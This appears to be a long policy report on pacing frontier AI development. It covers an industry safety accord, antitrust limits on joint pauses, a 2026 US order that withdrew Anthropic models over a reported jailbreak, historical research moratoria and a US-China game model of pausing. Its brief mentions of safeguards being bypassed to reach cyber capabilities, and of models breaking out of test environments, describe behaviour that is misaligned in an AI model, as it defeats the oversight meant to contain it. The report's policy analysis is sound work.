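Martin argues that companies will move money and staff to safety only when safety work is as profitable as making their models more capable. The accord does not make it more profitable. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, so it was under pressure to keep growing. On the day of the signing, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more capable and independent.

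Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Outside opinion was similarly divided. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a step towards self-regulation but said it left questions open. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concluded that it would need binding enforcement or federal oversight to work. Both views are compatible with the text, which may improve safety practices at companies that already want better ones but does not help a company that would like to slow down and fears its rivals.

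### Why rivals may not agree to slow down

The companies could use their regular meetings to negotiate a common pace, but that might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement whatever the justification, including agreements to restrict output. If three companies promised one another not to develop better products for six months, a court could easily treat that promise as one of them.

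Felstead, who works on AI policy at the Center for Law & AI Risk, applies the law to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, a company whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once researchers have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how the companies commit themselves:

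| Form of the pause | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself under public pressure | Low | There is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Intermediate | One company's failed test still holds back another's product |
| The companies sign an agreement with one another | High | Competitors are promising to restrict supply |

A pause is more likely to last if companies make firm promises, notify one another of failed tests, verify compliance and punish cheating. But each of these would help to prove in court that an illegal agreement existed, so the legally safest kind of pause is the one that companies can most easily abandon.

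Arguing that the pause protects the public might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought anything from the companies. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to litigate the question for years. A successful plaintiff can collect three times the damage, so if a joint pause cost customers $1 billion, the companies could owe them $3 billion.

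Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of such cases may also deter companies from milder cooperation, such as testing models jointly or sharing information about dangers, even when the public would clearly benefit.

There is good reason for legal suspicion of an agreed slowdown. In Gan's model of three racing companies, slowing down together makes the world safer but also makes the companies more valuable. Real companies could also save money by jointly postponing expensive training runs, while customers waited longer for better products. Members of a cartel benefit in much the same way. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

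Martin suggests that companies could read Trump's signature on the accord as a sign that federal officials would overlook their cooperation. That would be weak protection, because customers and state attorneys general could still sue, and the next administration could take a different view.

Felstead thinks there are better remedies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce competition law, are already reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors. They could explain when they would judge a safety pause by its costs and benefits. Congress could go further and require developers to stop at specified levels of capability. Companies that obeyed such a law would not be conspiring, so most of the legal problem would disappear. He opposes a general exemption from competition law because it could become cover for ordinary collusion.

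### Eighteen days in June

The government had already shown that it could stop a release much faster than Congress could pass a law. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in any country. It could not separate foreign users from American ones on short notice, so it turned both models off for all customers.

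| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs an order creating a voluntary system for early government access to models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires licences, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| 26 June | The government lets selected American organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the remaining controls |

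The government issued the directive because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter did not explain the danger and that officials had given the company only spoken evidence. As Anthropic understood it, someone had asked Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The demonstration the company reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

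Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises more alarming reports. According to these, an American company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the unrestricted cyber capabilities, which include finding unknown flaws and writing working attacks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check either account.

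Anthropic also objected to the standard. It believes that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so a government that recalled models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. A country could slow its industry by demanding security that nobody can achieve. But this would delay public access, while companies could keep developing stronger models for their own use.

The legal basis was new as well. The Commerce Department relied partly on a 2018 law that covers emerging technologies essential to national security, and partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, knows of no earlier case in which the department treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The department also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had indicated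 otherwise. Congress was still considering a bill to give it that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### The terms of return and the dispute over motive

The models came back after Anthropic promised closer cooperation. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company would give federal authorities its most advanced models to test before release and would assign research teams to address the government's concerns. It would also work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. The scale could be useful, since part of the dispute was about how serious one jailbreak was. Apart from these commitments, Bove found, the market had returned to where it was before the order.

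Officials said they had acted to protect national security. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, complained to the White House before the order. At a congressional hearing described by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would not say whether Jassy had done so. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said. He said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, and that another part of the department was responsible for such evaluations. He also confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

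Critics had reason to suspect other motives, because Anthropic had already clashed with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Officials may have been sincerely worried and tried persuasion first, or they may have been punishing the company for disobedience. Amazon's role is also unclear, because it sells its own AI models but has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. The public evidence does not establish the motive, which would have mattered less under a proper procedure.

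Amodei was in an awkward position because he had asked for this kind of power. Two days before the letter arrived, he argued that the government should be able to stop dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's statement repeated that view, but called for a process set out in law that would be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

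### Who may halt a release

The order of 2 June lets developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it. Officials and the developer can then choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. Participation is voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part. Companies saw Anthropic lose its newest products overnight and are unlikely to refuse.

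OpenAI was more accommodating. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a "small group of trusted partners" and told the government who they were. In a statement that Mayer Brown quotes, the company called this a "short-term step" and said it expected to make the model more widely available within weeks.

This arrangement can slow releases a little, but it barely affects development. Thirty days of government testing delay a release by at most 30 days, and by less if the company would have spent some of that time on its own tests. Researchers can keep using the model in the meantime. Even the June order, the most drastic step so far, did not stop Anthropic from training new models or its American employees from using existing ones.

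The events in June therefore showed who can halt a release, at least until a court or Congress intervenes, but did not establish what level of danger justifies a halt, how a company can appeal, or who qualifies as a trusted partner. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules for everyone. Kessler expected more rules on releases but doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

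The order did settle, for a time, one of the larger transition decisions, which is who can use the most capable AI. For two weeks, access to two of the world's most capable models depended on nationality, and then the government gave access first to a list of American organisations. It dropped this distinction at the end of June, but a foreign hospital or ministry that relies on American AI now knows it could lose access in an evening, which gives its government a reason to look for other suppliers.

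### A law that sets the pace

In November, Amodei outlined legislation he would like Congress to pass. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could then see what companies were building. Two other measures would affect speed directly. Every developer would have to observe the waiting period before using a much stronger model for AI research, and the government could block training that was too risky.

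Such a law would avoid the main weaknesses of both the accord and the June order. It would bind every American developer, spare them the competition-law problem and let them know the rules in advance. It would also cover training and internal use, which the Commerce Department did not restrict.

Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed the rules. Mowshowitz agrees with both positions but thinks liability alone is not enough. One reason is that a company worth $1 trillion cannot pay for $5 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit does not make it careful enough about the worst disasters.

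Axios reported that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Trent had made a similar complaint in September, writing that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat" around the companies already there. Amodei's support for stricter state laws and continued liability counts against this charge, because a company that wanted easy rules would be unlikely to ask for either.

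But a speed limit can protect the leading company even if that company's motives are good. Suppose a rival is three months behind and both companies have to halve their speed. The rival then needs six months to reach the leader's current level, and the leader has twice as long to sell the better product. Legislators could reduce this advantage by applying the limit only to the most capable models, so that companies further behind could catch up.

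Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere, but thinks that no AI company should design its own supervision. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock-market listing. (Altman said later in September that OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could make "confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.)

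Karpf mainly objects to comparing embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. AI evaluators without such government backing would earn far less than the people they were checking, unless the company's own backers paid them, and many would eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at Enron. This objection is strong against the voluntary plan of September but weaker against the law Amodei proposed in November, provided the government pays the evaluators and acts on what they find.

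Karpf also mentions an alternative that needs no new law. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, argues that the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm their products cause. That would make carelessness more expensive, but it would work mainly after the harm had happened.

### How much slower, and for how long?

To set a pace, a legislature would need something to measure and limit. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests minimum shares of compute that companies would give to certain uses, which the government would adjust as it measured the capabilities of their best models. Some of the tests would be private so that companies could not train their models to pass them. The government could also cap the capability of the models that companies use to automate AI research, and raise the cap over time.

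The government would have to adjust limits on compute frequently. In Gan's model of the takeoff, cutting the share of compute that a company spends on stronger models from 50% to 12.5% would halve the pace of research. But a company's total compute quadruples every year in the model, so the company would be back at its original pace a year later unless the government had cut the share again, to about 3%. This calculation leaves out the help that researchers get from better AI, which would require even tighter limits. A Congress that takes four years to pass a law could not make these changes itself, so it would have to give an agency broad discretion.

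People who want a full stop think this concedes too much. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that competent management and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If that claim is wrong, companies that follow every rule will still build something they cannot control, only somewhat later. Aguirre therefore wants the US government to ask companies to stop before that point. Some supporters of an international halt admit that it would give up the American lead, sacrifice useful technology and hurt financial markets, but they consider the race more dangerous. Amodei replies that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

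His reply depends on how long the United States could slow down alone. If American companies stopped while Chinese companies kept their current speed, the lead that Amodei estimates would last 6 to 12 months at most. If American companies moved at half speed, the lead would last twice as long, but they would still be only 6 to 12 months behind their original schedule when China caught up. Before the United States lost its lead, a national slowdown could therefore provide at most about half of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. It might provide somewhat more in practice, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would probably slow down too.

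## How did moratoria in other fields end?

Governments and scientists have paused dangerous work before. The nuclear powers stopped testing weapons in 1958, and that halt ended when the Soviet Union set off 45 explosions in 65 days. Biologists put off certain DNA experiments in 1974, and the US government stopped paying for some virus research in 2014. Both of those pauses ended when new rules were ready. In 2015, leading geneticists agreed that nobody should yet create babies with edited genes. That restraint has mostly survived, although one scientist broke it within three years.

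### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. They usually grew this recombinant DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with a virus that can cause tumours, and a colleague warned him that bacteria carrying its genes might endanger laboratory workers. Berg paused his experiments. In 1973, other researchers gave *E. coli* a gene for resistance to an antibiotic, and scientists at a conference that year asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers.

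In July 1974, in a letter to the journal *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They admitted that their concern was about potential risks, since there was almost no experimental evidence. They wanted the deferral to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

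Many scientists protested against the moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with several lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists decided, though not unanimously, that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of containment, from a laboratory where nobody may eat or smoke to one where staff pass through airlocks and shower on the way out.

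The participants also realised they could breed bacteria that barely survive outside a laboratory, which would make many experiments far safer. They continued to defer a few experiments, including work with DNA from highly dangerous organisms. In July 1976, NIH issued guidelines that turned these ideas into detailed rules. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

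The general halt lasted seven months, and the official rules took another 17 months. Congress never passed a law on the subject. NIH could enforce its guidelines because it paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money. As researchers gained experience, they found that the dangers were minimal, and the guidelines could be amended.

### What Asilomar left out

The scientists at Asilomar settled how to do the research safely, but not who should own the technology or what people should use it for. In *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology), Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha point out that the organisers explicitly excluded ethics and deliberate misuse. Participants hardly discussed ecology, and nobody from the developing world attended. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."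 Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, adds that Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was not there to explain their danger.

The pause delayed experiments, but universities and investors went on deciding some of the omitted questions, including who would profit from the research. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method of making recombinant DNA. Its inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed the letter asking others to pause their experiments. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first big company based on the method, in April 1976, three months before NIH issued its rules.

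A quarter of a century later, leaders of the conference met again at Asilomar. They agreed that it had succeeded only because the organisers had limited it to safety, according to an article by the reunion's organiser in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). This is believable, because 150 people can agree on safety measures such as airlocks in four days, but probably not on whether parents may alter their children's genes.

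But the narrow agenda may also have changed what the public argued about. In the early 1970s, people debated how far scientists should go in altering human nature. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the period, the American debate moved to laboratory accidents and regulation between about 1975 and 1977. The later fights over genetically modified crops involved boycotts, import restrictions and wrecked research plots. Jasanoff and her colleagues see these fights as the public reopening everything that Asilomar had excluded. By then, companies had crops to sell. The fights might have happened even with a broader agenda, since a few biologists in 1975 could not have settled the matter for the world's farmers.

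In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the public took part in the decision without stopping the research for long. In the summer of 1976, the city council imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of residents to study them. Early the next year, it let the work go ahead with extra safeguards. More towns near Boston later passed similar laws. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, academic scientists resented these laws, but biotechnology companies and their investors came to like having predictable rules.

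### Nuclear tests

The nuclear powers stopped testing weapons without agreeing how the halt would end. By 1958, many people were afraid of radioactive fallout, and the Soviet Union announced in March that it was suspending its tests. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, while the three countries negotiated a permanent ban. All three hurried to finish more tests before the halt, and the last Soviet test before it was on 3 November, after the talks had begun.

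The negotiators disagreed mainly about inspection. Scientists from both sides had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect nearly all sizeable explosions, but an underground test could look like an earthquake. As Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, while the Soviets wanted a veto over such visits. The two sides moved closer to agreement in the spring of 1960, but then the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane over its territory, and relations worsened. France, which had not joined the halt, tested four bombs in 1960 and 1961, and Soviet diplomats warned that this might force their country to resume testing.

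By the summer of 1961, the Soviet and US governments were both under pressure to resume nuclear tests. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted to look strong during a crisis over Berlin. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) reports that on 10 July he told his weapons scientists that tests would resume that autumn, and lost his temper when the physicist Andrei Sakharov objected. In the United States, a Gallup poll that month found that the public favoured resuming tests by more than two to one, even if the Soviets did not. But in August, President Kennedy's scientific advisers told him that there was no urgent technical need to resume and no evidence that the Soviets were testing secretly.

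The Soviet Union announced on 30 August that it would resume testing and did so on 1 September, 34 months after its last explosion. In about four months, its scientists designed and built the largest bomb ever exploded, partly by reusing a casing from an abandoned project.

### How ready the Americans were

American officials had intended to stay ready to test, but the country's ability to do so declined. An Air Force unit's *Readiness Report, 1 April 1959* quotes an order to do nothing that would reduce its ability to test immediately after a moratorium. William Ogle, who helped run the tests, wrote *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985) for the Department of Energy. It describes how the United States dismantled most of its Pacific test site. The military organisation that ran the Pacific tests closed on 30 June 1961, ten days before Khrushchev's meeting.

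The Americans were better prepared in Nevada, where other projects had kept the contractors and technicians busy. Officials worried that visible preparations would look like bad faith at the talks, so they put off buying cable and charged some of the tunnel work to a research programme on detecting underground tests.

On 5 September Kennedy ordered underground tests, and the first took place ten days later. To meet the date, officials put the schedule ahead of what the test would measure. The first American test in the atmosphere came in late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet ones had begun.

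Kennedy blamed the slow restart of American nuclear testing partly on the nature of a free society. In a White House address, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), he said that top scientists would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never take place, and that laboratories could not be kept ready in case another country broke an agreement. He promised never again to offer a moratorium without inspections. But he also said that the Soviet tests had not made the Soviet Union superior, and that the danger would come from further Soviet tests if the West made no progress. The slow restart was not a disaster because the United States had more than a few months to respond.

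The superpowers soon made up for the tests they had missed. From 1953 to 1958, they and Britain had carried out 231 atmospheric tests, or about 39 a year. In 1961 and 1962, the two superpowers set off more than 200 explosions, an average of at least 50 a year from 1959 to 1962, even though they tested nothing for most of that period. The later count includes underground tests, so the two are not exactly comparable. The Americans hurried partly because they expected a treaty to stop them.

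That treaty came in August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could detect the other's explosions without sending inspectors. It allowed underground tests because the two sides still could not agree on inspections, although by then Kennedy would consider five or six a year and Khrushchev had suggested two or three. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not slow the arms race. American tests rose from an average of 19 a year in the 1950s to 43 in the 1960s, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

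Because of the experience of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support for future treaties depend on keeping the ability to resume nuclear testing, as a paper from Air University explains. Congress halted testing again in 1992, and 30 years later the United States had still not resumed. By then, its laboratories had supercomputers and other ways to check old warheads without exploding them.

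### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other pathogen new abilities, sometimes making it deadlier or easier to catch. Scientists do it to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic, but an altered virus could escape and start one. In 2012, influenza researchers voluntarily stopped some of this work for a year. On 17 October 2014, after a series of safety failures at its laboratories that year, the US government stopped new funding for studies that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) explains that the pause was meant to allow a formal review of risks and benefits.

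The pause affected 21 projects, and officials later let ten of them continue, according to the NIH director's account in Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. HHS, the US health department, explained that the pause did not generally cover the monitoring of natural influenza strains. Private and foreign laboratories could carry on.

US officials promised to end the pause on gain-of-function research when they had a new policy. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that they expected to finish in 2015, but they took until 19 December 2017. The new policy allowed such research case by case. Independent experts had to assess the safety, benefits and ethics of the most dangerous proposals before the health department would consider funding them. According to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, some experts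 said that the government had still not settled how scientists should publish risky results.

The decision did not last. The Covid-19 pandemic revived the argument, partly because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory. In 2024, the Biden administration wrote a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in the meantime. By July, more than ten years after the first pause, NIH had suspended dozens of studies while the government reconsidered much the same question.

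### Babies with edited genes

CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for editing DNA, made it practical to change the genes of a human embryo. A child born from that embryo could pass the changes on. In March 2015, a group that included Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter, called for scientists to hold back from such changes. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to use the technique in the clinic until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate. They said laboratory research could continue.

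Critics thought scientists were again taking charge of a public question. The Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *a prudent moratorium on editing our genes* argued that no amount of technical detail could settle whether parents and citizens should change their descendants' genes. It also argued that a moratorium that did not provide for continuing public debate would bypass democracy.

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had tried to edit to protect them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Many other countries already banned this, and in the United States, Congress had barred regulators from considering any application for a clinical trial.

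In 2019, Berg and 17 others proposed a firmer arrangement. Each country would promise not to allow the practice for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and would then have to give public notice and consult others before permitting any particular use. Governments did not adopt the plan. In May 2025, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

By then, heritable editing had attracted investors. Preventive, an American company, announced in October 2025 that it had raised $30 million to study whether the technique could be made safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive's backers included OpenAI's Sam Altman. Another company, Manhattan Genomics, was also working towards editing embryos to prevent disease.

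### What made a pause hold?

| | Who stopped | How long | What they decided meanwhile | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists worldwide, for two kinds of experiment | 7 months from July 1974 | How to match precautions to risk | The Asilomar meeting, then NIH rules |
| Nuclear tests | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | 34 months from November 1958 | Very little, because talks stalled over inspection | Soviet tests in September 1961 |
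| Gain-of-function research | The US government, as a funder | 38 months from October 2014 | To allow the work case by case | A new review policy, though a second pause began in 2025 |
| Heritable editing | Scientists, supported by many national laws | Since 2015, with a breach in 2018 | Stricter laws in China, but no shared test for when to proceed | Not over, though companies are preparing |

Four cases are too few to prove why a pause lasts. But in both of the pauses that ended as planned, a single funder controlled most of the work, nobody was yet making much money from it, the organisers said what would end the pause, and people used the time to prepare for resuming.

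The nuclear halt collapsed even though only three governments had to keep it, so a small number of participants was not enough by itself. NIH's role mattered more, because laboratories that ignored its guidelines could lose their grants. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, but their money comes from investors and customers, so no public agency can stop them by withholding grants. The suppliers of advanced chips come closest to having that kind of control, but they profit when AI companies expand.

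AI differs even more from the biological cases in what people would lose by waiting. The Asilomar statement says that recombinant DNA had no practical application yet. Even so, some scientists complained about the drawbacks of caution. At an earlier meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale said that safety measures would reduce the number of grants and slow the fight against cancer, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. AI companies already have large businesses to protect, and a long pause could threaten the survival of one that is losing money, as Anthropic was in 2025. A pause on AI in the early 2010s would have been closer to Asilomar, but researchers then would have had little idea what to prepare for.

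### Exits and preparation

The condition for ending a pause can be too vague or take too long to meet. Berg and his colleagues asked for a meeting within months, so scientists knew when they could argue for resuming. The virus researchers had to wait for a policy that had no deadline and arrived two years late. The summit's condition for editing babies, broad agreement in society, is even harder to apply because nobody can say when it has been met. It may work as a ban for as long as a sizeable minority objects.

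AI companies have tended to set dates for ending pauses without saying what must happen first. Anthropic gave January as the earliest end of its training delay, but Amodei did not publish a test that outsiders could use to judge whether the company should extend it. The 1974 letter had elements of both a date, which makes a pause easier to end, and a test, which makes it more useful.

The biologists' task was also unusually convenient because they could develop weakened bacteria and better laboratories without doing the experiments they had deferred. AI researchers can do some comparable work during a training pause, such as improving security or studying existing models, but they cannot examine a model that nobody has trained. In 2023, Anthropic borrowed the idea of matching precautions to risk, basing its AI safety levels loosely on those of biological laboratories. But Anthropic graded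 its own models, whereas NIH set the rules for researchers who depended on its funding.

AI also has no good equivalent of bacteria that die outside the laboratory. Models broke out of their test environments in 2026, and no developer can recall a stolen or published copy.

### After someone breaks a pause

After He Jiankui announced his experiment, no rival laboratory hurried to produce its own edited babies, because scientists lost nothing by holding back and risked prison if they copied him. The United States, by contrast, resumed nuclear testing within 15 days of the Soviet explosions, because its leaders feared that further Soviet tests would eventually give the Soviet Union a military advantage.

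A pause in AI training would probably be more like the nuclear moratorium. A company that resumed in secret might gain customers, and a state might gain weapons or better hackers. Rivals would then have strong reasons to resume too, even if they still thought the pause was wise.

AI companies could restart much faster after a pause than the Americans did in the Pacific. Kennedy's objection that scientists will not wait around applies less to these companies, which can keep their engineers and data centres busy serving customers and improving existing models. Being able to restart quickly gives each company some protection if another one cheats. It also makes cheating easier, because a company that can restart in days has few preparations for others to notice. Khrushchev's scientists needed more than seven weeks between their orders and their first explosion, and American intelligence still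 did not warn Kennedy in time.

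## Could the United States and China keep to a pause?

Many people doubt that the United States and China would ever agree to pause AI, or keep to an agreement if they made one, because a government could break it secretly. The Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear tests, but a government could say nothing while its companies trained stronger models in a hidden data centre.

The usual objection to a pause is that whoever stops alone falls behind. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that a ban in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that the head of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, had announced plans for superintelligence backed by more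 than $53 billion. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) quote this reply in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and use game theory to test it.

### How far behind is China?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) put the American lead at around seven months, and that autumn Amodei estimated it at 6 to 12 months at most. The gap may have narrowed since. On 3 December, the AI writer Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

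Most of these figures measure how long ago American companies had models as good as the best Chinese models are now. They rely on models that outsiders can test, so they leave out any that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic has stopped the general release of its new models, so the measured gap could shrink while the real gap grows.

If American companies stopped, China would probably take longer to catch up than the length of its current lag, because its developers would have less and less to learn from American models.

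### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues describe a game in which two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state that pauses can still win later, and if it does, its AI is completely safe. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both states.

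Four variables determine what the states do. The capability gap is the leader's head start. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser benefits as much as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The harm from losing control is measured against a safe win, so a value of 2 means a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The fourth is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and the greater it is, the less a head start guarantees victory.

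Suppose the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale). If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82%. If an unsafe win counts as a loss of 1, racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1), or 0.57, so racing is the better choice. If it counts as a loss of 2, racing alone is worth only 0.45, and a state that expects its rival to pause should pause too.

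But when the cost is 2, a state that expects its rival to race should still race. If it paused, its chance of winning would fall to 18%, and it would still face most of the danger. Both states would prefer a joint pause, but each will race if it doesn't trust the other to pause.

The table shows which outcome occurs at each level of harm from losing control, calculated from Roussel and colleagues' formulas for the same kind of race.

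| Leader's chance of winning if both do the same | Both race | Both pause only if they trust each other | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 60% | Below 2.1 | 2.1 to 6.9 | Never | Above 6.9 |
| 90% | Below 1.0 | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 | Above 3.7 |

The more the states fear losing control of AI, the more likely they are to pause. A large lead lets the leader pause without much risk of losing the race, but the laggard may then gamble on racing because that is its only real chance of winning.

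A pause is easier to reach when the winner's advantage is smaller. If that advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the cost at which two equal states can agree to pause falls from 1.6 to 0.8, and the cost above which they pause even without trust falls from 8.9 to 5.9. A credible promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could therefore help. More uncertainty also helps, because neither state can count on winning a sprint. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2.

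The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction is often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of them saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on a similar scale. In the model, a racer is assumed to gain speed in proportion to the safety it gives up, so a higher figure makes a joint pause more attractive and also makes it more important to trust the other side. At 30%, two equal states could agree to pause even if the harm from a disaster were only 0.6, but neither would pause alone unless the harm exceeded 21.

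The model assumes that a pause removes all the danger, which nobody knows how to do. If some danger remained, states would gain less by waiting than the model implies.

Governments' beliefs about the danger matter more than whether those beliefs are true. Roussel and colleagues argue that alarm is growing, citing opinion polls, open letters and the government AI safety institutes founded since 2023. They conclude that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume. But most of their evidence comes from the United States and Britain, and it is weak evidence of what China's leaders think. One co-author is Aguirre, whose institute campaigns for a ban.

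### How much time is there to respond?

A state chooses only once in that game. In a real pause, either side could secretly resume at any time, so Gan asks how long two countries would keep preferring to comply. He adds a follower to his takeoff model that progresses through its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning closes about a tenth of the gap each month.

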